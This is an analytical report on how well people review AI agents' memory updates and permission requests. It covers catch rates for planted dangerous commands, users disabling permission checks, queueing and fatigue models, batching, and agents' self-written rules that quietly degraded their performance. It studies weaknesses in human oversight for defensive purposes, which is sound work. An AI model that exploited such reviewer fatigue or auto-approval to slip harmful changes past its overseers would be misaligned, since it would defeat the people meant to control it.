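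A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Python skill also helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

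People are also more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on monitoring, in which observers detect less as the signal becomes rarer and the watch lasts longer. One explanation comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people can tell harmful cases from harmless ones and how suspicious they must be before they object.

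Suppose that each update gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions vary at random around an average, which is *s* standard deviations higher for harmful updates. Let *k* be how many times worse the reviewer considers it to approve a harmful update than to reject a harmless one. A reviewer who minimises the total cost of both mistakes then has the catch rate

d = Φ( s/2 − ln[(1 − p)/(kp)] / s )

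where p is the share of harmful updates, as before, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If s = 2 and both mistakes count equally (k = 1), the reviewer catches 84% of harmful updates when half of all updates are harmful. When 1 in 200 is harmful, as in the invented example of 40 updates a day, the same reviewer, with equally good judgement, catches 5%. When harm is this rare, even a fairly suspicious update is much more likely to be harmless, so a reviewer who weighs both mistakes equally will let it through.

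A reviewer who considers a harmful approval 100 times worse than a needless rejection (k = 100) catches 74% of harmful updates at the same low rate of harm, but also rejects 9% of the harmless ones, or between three and four a day. Telling reviewers how much damage a mistaken approval could do might therefore help them catch more harmful updates, but also lead them to reject more harmless ones.

The rarity of harmful requests is a less convincing explanation for approving them when the danger is obvious. If s = 4, one request in 50 is harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula gives a catch rate of 85%. Anthropic described its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so most of the testers who approved them probably either did not read them or did not understand them.

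### What developers do with permission requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they examined requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests.

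*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs reported closer review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, which is mildly encouraging for memory gates that show a diff.

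Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

Many users also let agents run commands without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. It also found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

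Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports fell into both groups). These reports can't be used to calculate how often users catch harmful actions, because nobody files a report when a refusal prevents the damage. They suggest that a strict approval rule can fail because people switch it off, as well as because they stop reading.

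People who use automatic approval more often may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the agent's work instead of reviewing each request. Watching the work helps less with changes to the agent's memory, because a bad note may have no visible effect until a later session.

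### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user's approval before it starts a task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The same people evidently don't approve everything an agent asks them to.

Part of the difference is probably that plans contain more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

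A plan is also easier to judge than a command because it describes the intended result in ordinary language, and users know what result they want. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains. Users lose little by rejecting a plan before work begins, and may save an hour, whereas refusing a command delays a job they want finished.

Memory updates resemble both. The note about port 2222 is in plain language, and an owner who knows the server can judge it. But such notes are short and frequent, and they come after the interesting part of the work, when the owner may have moved on. So we can't use the 39% to estimate how often people would object to a bad update. A rejected plan also doesn't show that the user would have noticed one dangerous line in a plan they otherwise liked.

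### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It took the later figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but as with the boards in the FCA's review, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because the 3% of requests that users refuse could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

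Reviewers also disagree about which actions should be rejected. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), which models how reviewers tire, had people label 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So a low rejection rate may come from a reviewer's high tolerance for risk.

A long run of approvals doesn't show what users want either. Salerno and colleagues warn that it may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to approve similar requests in future. Memorywire's shortcut for consistent decisions could turn unexamined approvals into a standing rule.

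*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists better evidence that reviewers examine what they approve, including how long decisions take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and how well they do in a sample of checked reviews. The paper also describes planting proposals that contain a material error and using software to block them before they can do harm. This applies Anthropic's method to the actual reviewers.

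An owner could test memory approval by having the software occasionally insert a false entry into a colleague's queue and discard it after the decision. A precise estimate would take many planted entries. If the colleague catches 3 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Planted entries also make bad updates more common, which may make the colleague more alert than usual. The extra alertness would be welcome, but the measured rate would then overstate how often the colleague catches bad updates in a queue without tests.

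### What a 13.6% catch rate would mean

In the invented example, the agent proposes 40 updates a day, of which an average of 0.2 are harmful. If the owner caught harmful updates at the 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop 0.2 × 0.136 = 0.027 a day, or about one every 37 working days. Over those 37 days, the owner would read nearly 1,500 proposals, and about six harmful updates would take effect. The owner would stop one every 100 working days at the late-session rate of 5%, and about one every eight at the 60% rate from Yan's per-action group.

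These figures are illustrative, because nobody has shown that any of the three rates applies to memory. The rate for memory updates could be lower than 13.6%, since a wrong note about a server looks more ordinary than a clearly dangerous command. It could be higher, because owners know their own systems and can read a queue when they have time.

Under the formula for expected harm, a catch rate of 13.6% reduces harm about as much as removing bad entries after seven working days instead of eight.

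## What happens when updates arrive faster than people can review them?

The agent in the invented example proposes 40 updates a day. If each review takes three minutes, its owner spends two hours a day reviewing them. A company with several agents could easily produce four times as many updates, which would take one person a full eight-hour working day to review. Any further updates would have to wait or take effect unread.

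### How the wait grows

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this situation with two rates: μ, the number of updates a reviewer can handle in a day, and λ, the number that arrive. In the simplest version, updates arrive at random moments, review times vary randomly, and one reviewer takes the updates in order. The mean time from an update's arrival to the decision on it is then

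W = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs three minutes per update and does nothing else for eight hours can review 160 updates a day (μ = 160). If 40 updates arrive each day, the average time from an update's arrival to the end of its review (W) is 1/120 of a working day, or four minutes, including the three-minute review.

| Updates per day | Spare capacity per day | Mean time to a decision | Time to clear an extra 40 updates |
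|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 4 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 150 | 10 | 48 minutes | 4 working days |
| 158 | 2 | 4 hours | 20 working days |

Going from 150 to 158 updates a day adds about 5% to the work but makes the average wait five times as long. A reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, so clearing a backlog takes spare capacity. At 160 or more updates a day, the reviewer has no spare capacity and the backlog keeps growing. At 200 a day, it would reach a full day's work after four days.

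Few people review all day. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers and found that the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. An owner who can spare one hour a day can review 20 updates in that time, so even the 40 updates in the example would be too many.

Uneven review times make the wait longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait before a review is proportional to 1 + c², where c² is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. The simple queue has c² = 1. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean time an update spends waiting and being reviewed, at 150 updates a day, would fall from 48 minutes to about 26. With c² = 4, it would rise to nearly two hours. Review times for memory updates probably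 vary a lot, because an owner can confirm a port number in seconds but may need half an hour to review a new skill.

At 158 updates a day, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the mean time from four hours to about four minutes, though each reviewer would be idle half the time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, concludes from similar mathematics that a company can't decide which cases need human review without also deciding how many people to employ.

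### What a delay costs

Many updates can wait without much harm. While the note about port 2222 is in the queue, the agent tries port 22 in its next session, fails and looks up the right number again. Because it can't see pending entries, it may also draft the same note again, so a long queue can grow longer as duplicates accumulate.

Delay does more harm when the waiting update is a correction. Suppose a wrong entry spoils a quarter of an agent's work, and the agent has already proposed deleting it. If the proposal waits four hours behind routine updates, the entry spoils another hour of work. The formula counts only the reviewer's working hours, so it leaves out the overnight wait for a correction that an agent drafts in the evening.

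Reviewing corrections first would remove most of this delay. If 8 of the 158 daily updates are corrections and the reviewer always takes them next, their mean time to a decision falls from four hours to about six minutes. The other updates wait only about 12 minutes longer. An agent may wrongly label an update as a correction, so updates with that label should move up the queue but still be reviewed.

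Reviewers also forget what led to a change while it waits for review. In *Continuous Delivery Office Hours Ep.6*, an article published by a deployment software vendor, Fenton points out that developers become less familiar with older changes as they start new work. An owner who sees the port note within minutes remembers the failed login, but may not a week later.

### What AI-written code did to reviewers

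Some of the best measurements of overloaded reviewers come from software teams, where AI has increased the number of changes faster than teams have added reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

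The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and their additional reviews were quick approvals.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that the lost human reviews had not been preventing many failures. However, automated review had spread from about 19% of changes to 84% and may have made up for them. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents and maintainability problems.

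Other companies report the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the length of a typical change roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. In Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at another large company, 56% of those who answered the question said AI-written code had made it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% said it had made it easier. 47% said reviews that were less thorough than they wanted had become more common, and 19% said less common. One developer said of colleagues in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the invited developers responded to the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

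*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while changes waited much longer for a review. The typical change did not get smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. The study doesn't show how many of the approved changes were faulty, so some reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents were reliable.

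AI reviewers haven't clearly reduced the review workload. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the most overloaded people were the first to try it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers' workload rose after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, as contributors responded by submitting more changes.

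### How much a person can read

Three minutes per review is a reasonable assumption for short notes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier studies that advise against reviewing code faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, a reviewer can read ten lines in three minutes and needs half an hour for a 100-line skill. If one update in ten were such a skill, the average review would take 5.7 minutes, and daily capacity would fall from 160 reviews to 84. Plain text may be faster to read than code.

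Reviewers also give each file less attention as a change grows. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 code changes that each touched at least two files. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. They also cite an experiment with 106 participants, who were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. A wrong entry near the end of a long reorganised memory store may be similarly easy to miss.

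### Why owners approve in batches

Reviewers usually handle a long queue by approving updates in batches, which saves time. *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI review assistant, notes that every review has a fixed overhead, mainly from switching attention. If switching takes one of the three minutes spent on each review, a batch of 50 updates takes 101 minutes instead of 150, and daily capacity rises from 160 updates to nearly 240.

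The chance that a batch of b updates contains at least one harmful update is

1 − (1 − p)^b

If 1 in 200 updates is harmful, the chance that a batch of 50 contains at least one harmful update is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. For a week's 200 updates, it is 63%. This calculation assumes that harmful updates occur independently. If one misleading document causes several bad notes, the harmful updates will be concentrated in fewer batches.

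On average, one in 200 updates is harmful, whether a person approves them together or separately. But a harmful update is harder to find when many take effect at once. Suppose an agent's work gets worse the day after a batch of 50 takes effect. An engineer could remove half of the updates, test the agent, and keep halving the group that contains the fault. If a single update is to blame, this takes up to six rounds. Each round needs many trial tasks because an agent's results vary between attempts.

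Batching also discourages rejection. A reviewer who must accept or refuse 50 updates as a whole has to give up 49 harmless ones to stop one harmful one. If the reviewer considers approving a harmful update 100 times worse than rejecting a harmless one, approving it will seem only about twice as bad as losing the other 49, so a vague doubt about one line will seldom lead to a rejection.

Rollback has the same problem, since restoring the version from before the batch also removes the 49 good updates. If the owner discovers the fault a week later, rolling back also removes everything the agent has saved since, unless the software can undo one update at a time. These difficulties are consistent with DORA's finding that larger batches of software changes are associated with more failures.

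### Reading together without releasing together

A reviewer who sees updates one at a time can also miss problems that are only visible when updates are compared. For example, three sessions might produce three notes: the staging server uses port 2222, all company servers use port 2222, and the staging server has moved back to port 22. Each is plausible on its own, but a reviewer who reads them together will see that they can't all be right. A reviewer who sees updates in groups can also notice that ten new rules came from the same web page, which would be a reason to check that page.

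Rahman and colleagues offer some support for this. In changes to two or three files, more than 60% of the files later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 35% in changes to ten files and over 59% in changes to more than twenty. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Their measure of bugs is crude. They counted a file as faulty if the next change to it included a bug-fixing commit, identified by words such as "fix" or "error", and 57% of all files met that definition. The files in a code change also usually serve a common purpose, while fifty memory entries from one day may be unrelated, so the result supports grouping updates by subject more than by date.

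An owner can get the benefits of a grouped view without releasing the updates together. The owner can read all the notes about the staging server on one screen and decide on each separately, and the software can store each as an entry that can be undone alone, so rejecting one note doesn't affect the others. Staggering when the approved notes take effect would also make a fault easier to trace, but it creates a second queue. If each update needs an hour of observation, only eight can take effect in a working day.

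### When more review catches less

A heavy load may also reduce the catch rate. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a decline of this kind. In the model, a reviewer who has reached review number ℓ catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before their attention declines. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

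Turan applied this formula to 125 agent actions, 83 of which were risky enough to need a person's approval or a block. An AI guard scored each action, let the low-scoring ones through and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. With C = 25, the best setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

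Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people. The result shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but an owner can't use it to work out how many updates a day are too many. Also, two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in any ordinary queue of memory updates.

The order of the reviews matters too. Even a tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so an extra review does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, sending every action for review would let through no more dangerous ones than sending fewer. Real reviewers might still do worse when sent everything, because someone who sees 125 requests waiting may hurry through all of them.

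If the reviewer in the invented example starts fresh each morning, the curve gives an average catch rate of 94% at 40 updates a day and 43% at 158. With four times as many updates, the reviewer would let through about 38 times as many harmful ones. The ratio is this large mainly because a fresh reviewer in the model misses nothing. If a fresh reviewer caught 60%, as in Yan's per-action group, and the rate fell by the same proportions as in the curve, the ratio would be about seven.

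Reviewers may check less under pressure even if they aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds

π* = θ/(κK)

Here K is the loss from an error that gets through, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the loss from the delay that a minute of checking causes for everything else in the queue. A busier queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets more drafts pass unexamined. In one calculation, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold for examining a draft from about 11% to 33%, because the extra checking lengthened the queue. The reviewer became less willing to examine doubtful drafts as they became more common. This is also theory, but it suggests that telling an overloaded reviewer to be more careful won't help much unless the queue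 gets shorter.

### Limiting what enters the queue

An agent can draft an update in seconds at almost no cost, so it can easily propose more updates than people can review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists only in name when updates keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, and recommends limiting what enters the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that companies set a maximum load for each reviewer and require the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers when that load is exceeded.

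A limit on memory updates should cover length as well as number. Otherwise an agent limited to 20 updates a day could put five lessons into each. Some developers quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) describe a similar rule for code, where colleagues won't review a change of 500 lines or more. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need about two and a half hours for a change just under that limit.

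The owner must also decide what happens to updates that nobody has reviewed in time. If software approves them automatically, sign-off only delays updates on the busiest days. *SARC* lists refusal by default as one response to an overloaded queue. When memory updates are refused, the agent learns more slowly but keeps working with what it already has. But refusing a correction by default would be a mistake, because the harmful entry would stay in use.

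## Can a careful reviewer tell from the text what an update will do?

Even without fatigue, habit or a long queue, an owner who knows the system well and has plenty of time can approve a harmful update if nothing in its text reveals the harm.

A written rule affects results by changing what the agent does. A reader can often predict how the agent's behaviour will change, but it is much harder to predict whether that will make the work better or worse, even for people who write such instructions professionally.

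### A length limit that made an agent worse at coding

In April 2026, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt of Claude Code because the new model wrote longer answers than its predecessor. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff tested the length limit for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations they ran, and the company released it with the new model on 16 April. Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code was getting worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew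 the limit on 20 April.

A 3% drop is small, and if a company runs enough evaluations, one may fall that much by chance. Chance is less likely here because both models dropped, though Anthropic gives no margin of error. It concluded that the limit, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality.

A careful reader might have been suspicious of the 25-word limit, because Anthropic already knew that longer answers made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems. But the reader couldn't have told from the text whether 25 words was too few, or how much the limit would reduce quality. The first evaluations didn't show this either, because they covered too little.

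People wrote this instruction, and Anthropic tested it far more than most owners would test a memory entry. But the model receives a system prompt in much the same way as a line from a rule file, so the effects of agents' own updates should also be hard to predict.

Another fault from the same period was in ordinary code. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each step remain available to the model. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

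Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer, along with the related code it needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, so the fault was visible to a reviewer with enough skill and context. But additional text probably wouldn't have shown a reader the 3% drop.

### Agents follow rule files without solving more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, measured how rule files affect four coding agents. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular software projects that had no rule file and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. They worked without a rule file, with one generated by an AI model, or, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

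| Rule file | Projects | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | Popular | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Generated by a model | Lesser-known | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by developers | Lesser-known | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The files did affect the agents' behavior. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With a rule file, they also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

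A reviewer who approved a rule to use uv would thus have predicted the agent's behaviour correctly, but could not have seen from the text that the whole file would raise costs by a fifth without helping the agent solve more tasks. That increase is itself a small harm to an owner who pays for every run.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 scored runs. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a rule file and 56% with one in its prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 59% without one and 57% with one. Khatri examined the runs that had narrowly failed and found mistakes in design or implementation that the facts in a rule file wouldn't have prevented.

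Khatri's study was too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Both studies used only Python projects and tested whole files, so the effects of a helpful line and a harmful one in the same file could have cancelled out.

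Some rules do what a reader would expect. One file in Khatri's study contained a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, though this comes from one project and very few tasks. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested data-formatting rules in projects where all the existing code used a different format. Agents followed the written rule and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials. Without any guidance, they never chose the required format. If a rule only sets a visible convention, reading it may be enough to judge its effect.

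Evidence on whether skills improve performance is mixed. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found that skills written by a model for broad families of tasks produced no significant gain across 56 tasks and nine model configurations. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that two models passed more tests when they had a skill document relevant to the task. A reviewer can judge relevance from the text, so reading may help sort useful skills from useless ones. However, according to the second study, a rewritten skill may not work just like the original.

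### Sensible rules that did harm

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied lessons that agents wrote for themselves. In one benchmark, the agent operates apps and finishes every task by calling a function that can also return an answer. One agent wrote itself a rule to always supply a concrete, non-empty answer in that call.

The rule sounds careful, but many of the tasks required only an action, with no answer. With rules like this in its prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. A model that reviewed the agent's work had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It saw only tasks on which the agent had used the rule, so it could not compare them with tasks done without it. Across 81 groups of lessons, the correlation between the model's tags and the measured effect on success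 was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A person who knew that many tasks expected no answer might have done better by objecting to the word "always" at once. But the owner of a general-purpose agent often doesn't know what tasks it will get next month.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested how well people can pick out useful rules. On 58 programming tasks that Claude Code solved only some of the time, it solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with either a set of carefully chosen best practices or rules drawn at random from other people's files. No set of rules performed significantly differently from any other, or from having no rules.

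They then removed 18 chosen rules one at a time on 35 tasks. Success rose by more than 5 points when they removed the rule to read existing tests, follow the code style, handle edge cases or preserve compatibility. Most programmers would approve all four rules. None of these four results was statistically significant, and each task is worth 2.9 points. The experiment therefore does not reliably identify bad rules, but it also provides no evidence that a rule is safe because it sounds sensible.

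### Why the same rule has different effects

The effect of an update *u* can be written as

effect(u) = S(M, R + u, T) − S(M, R, T)

where S is the average success of an agent with model M and existing instructions R on a mix of tasks T. A reviewer reads *u* and perhaps R, but has to guess how the model will respond and what tasks will come.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave the same 278-word rule file to four coding agents. Three scored within 2.5 points of their results without the file. The fourth, Codex, fell from 99.0% to 67.7% on hidden tests. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the file's length didn't cause the drop.

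Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a server from carrying out the same request twice, such as a customer's payment. The other limited the agent to exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify keys. Codex added a requirement for keys, while the other three agents kept to the task. Dhuri, who wrote the file, hadn't foreseen the conflict.

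Dhuri designed the tests on the view that the task should take priority, and the size of Codex's drop depends on that view. A bank might have preferred Codex's choice. The worst failures also came from only four small projects, and Dhuri ran each combination once. The experiment still shows that the same text can produce different behaviour in different agents, so an owner who approves a rule for one model has learned little about how another model will respond to it.

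*Prompt2Skill* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A ready-made skill cut the reading-test score of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, from 0.207 to 0.048. The score of the larger Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.738 to 0.657.

A new instruction's effect can depend on existing instructions even when they don't openly conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs of rules. In one pair, the rules raised success by 3 and 6 points when used alone but lowered it by 3 when used together. These differences amount to one or two tasks each, so chance could explain them. In another pair, one rule alone lowered success by 17 points, and adding the second brought it back to the level without rules. Such interactions could also make a large collection of memories harmful even if each memory is harmless alone.

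The same rule can raise or lower average success depending on the mix of tasks, which a reviewer can't see in the rule's text. In an invented example, a rule to always give an answer raises success by 5 points on tasks that need one and lowers it by 60 points on tasks that don't. If 5% of tasks need no answer, the rule raises average success by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 60 = 1.75 points. If the share is 10%, it lowers average success by 1.5 points.

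### A gatekeeper that checked the evidence

An approval process can require evidence that an update is needed. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026), in *Admitted Is Not Effective*, built such a process for a group of agents that fix problems in two open-source Python projects. After every ten pull requests (proposed code changes), an agent suggested edits to the group's rules and cited earlier review comments as evidence.

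A gatekeeper called the Notary decided whether to accept each proposed edit. Fixed software first checked whether the cited comments existed. A language model then judged whether those comments showed the problem in two separate changes, whether the rule was specific, and whether it contradicted other rules. The Notary accepted 55 of 89 proposals. It rejected 8 because they cited comments that didn't exist, 25 because the evidence was missing or came from a single case, and 1 because it contradicted another rule.

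The study covered 880 pull requests. The agents learned from 400 of them. The other 480 were attempts at 120 problems not used in the learning, 240 with the original rules and 240 with the final ones. The agents solved 62 with the original rules and 56 with the final ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Review comments fell from 114 to 100, but repeated runs with identical rules differed by about as much.

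A real improvement could have gone unnoticed, because 103 of the 120 problems had the same outcome in all four attempts. The agents also had little to learn from, since pull requests averaged 0.45 review comments each. And they may not have followed the admitted rules. When the researchers planted a rule that required a comment in each changed file, the agents complied in 65% of files. They followed a similar rule about each changed function in only 16% of functions. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also cite Treude and Baltes, who tested changes that Claude Code had proposed to stop specific unwanted actions. In seven informative tests, two changes eliminated the action, one reduced it and four did not reduce it.

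The Notary's judge was a language model, so its 62% admission rate doesn't estimate how often a person would approve a rule. The same model had also proposed the rules, so it may have had the same blind spots when judging them. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), three AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised about changes to rule files, even with access to the whole project. A human reviewer could well have rejected some of the 55 rules.

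A person reading the same proposals would still not have known the most important thing, which was whether the new rule would prevent the problem without harming other work. The cited comments showed only that the problem had occurred. Nobody had measured the rule's effects, and a human reviewer with better judgement could no more determine them from the text than a model could, unless the reviewer already knew the answer from experience.

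The gatekeeper may still have been useful. The experiment had no comparison group in which all 89 proposals took effect, so it can't show whether the 34 rejected ones would have done harm. Admitting rules that make no difference is also a smaller failure than admitting harmful ones.

### What reading can detect

Yang and colleagues analysed 2,870 pull requests that changed rule files in public projects. Nearly three quarters received no substantive review of the change, but the objections reviewers raised were usually sound. Two people checked 1,987 of these objections against the project, outside information and the author's response, and dismissed only 25 as mistaken.

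The table lists faults that a reviewer can find by comparing the text with something already known. The access key is an invented example. The unsupported claim comes from Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

| Fault | What the reviewer compares the text with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | How the project works | A rule file misdescribed what a test command runs |
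| Invented content | The files that exist | Instructions mentioned a "public" directory that the project didn't have |
| Outdated advice | Recent changes | A file described a problem that a newer tool had removed |
| Contradiction | Other rules and settings | A file and the project's settings required different versions of the same software |
| Wider permission | What the agent needs | A rule let the agent display any file, including one that might hold passwords |
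| Leaked secret | What a password or key looks like | An agent copied an access key from a log into its memory |
| Unsupported claim | The record it cites | A proposed rule cited a review comment that didn't exist |

Human reviewers most often commented on missing information, which accounted for about a quarter of their comments. They also asked whether a rule should exist at all. AI reviewers seldom asked this, and the answer depends on what the project's owners want.

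Some visible faults do no harm. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) checked 100 rule files for six commonly criticised faults and found that 62% repeated style rules that other software already enforced and 42% were too long. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on results, and Zhang and colleagues saw no decline with up to 50 rules. A reviewer who rejects every long or redundant update may prevent little harm.

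If reviewers can catch only faults that are visible in the text, their catch rate is

d = v × r

where v is the share of harmful updates with a visible fault and r is the share of those that the reviewer notices. Full attention can raise r to 1, but d can't exceed v. In the invented example with 0.2 harmful updates a day, suppose half have a visible fault. A perfect reader would still let one harmful update through every ten working days. A reader who noticed 60% of the visible faults would let one through about every seven.

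Nobody has measured v for memory updates. The studies of rule files suggest it is well below 1 for updates that advise an agent how to work, and probably higher for updates that record simple facts. Reading updates may also prevent more harm than the catch rate implies, because a leaked key or an unnecessary permission can cause far more damage than a rule that makes the agent slightly worse at coding.

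## What if every update is harmless but the total is not?

An owner who approves updates one at a time could judge each one sensibly and still end up with a harmful agent, because the agent acts on many stored entries at once.

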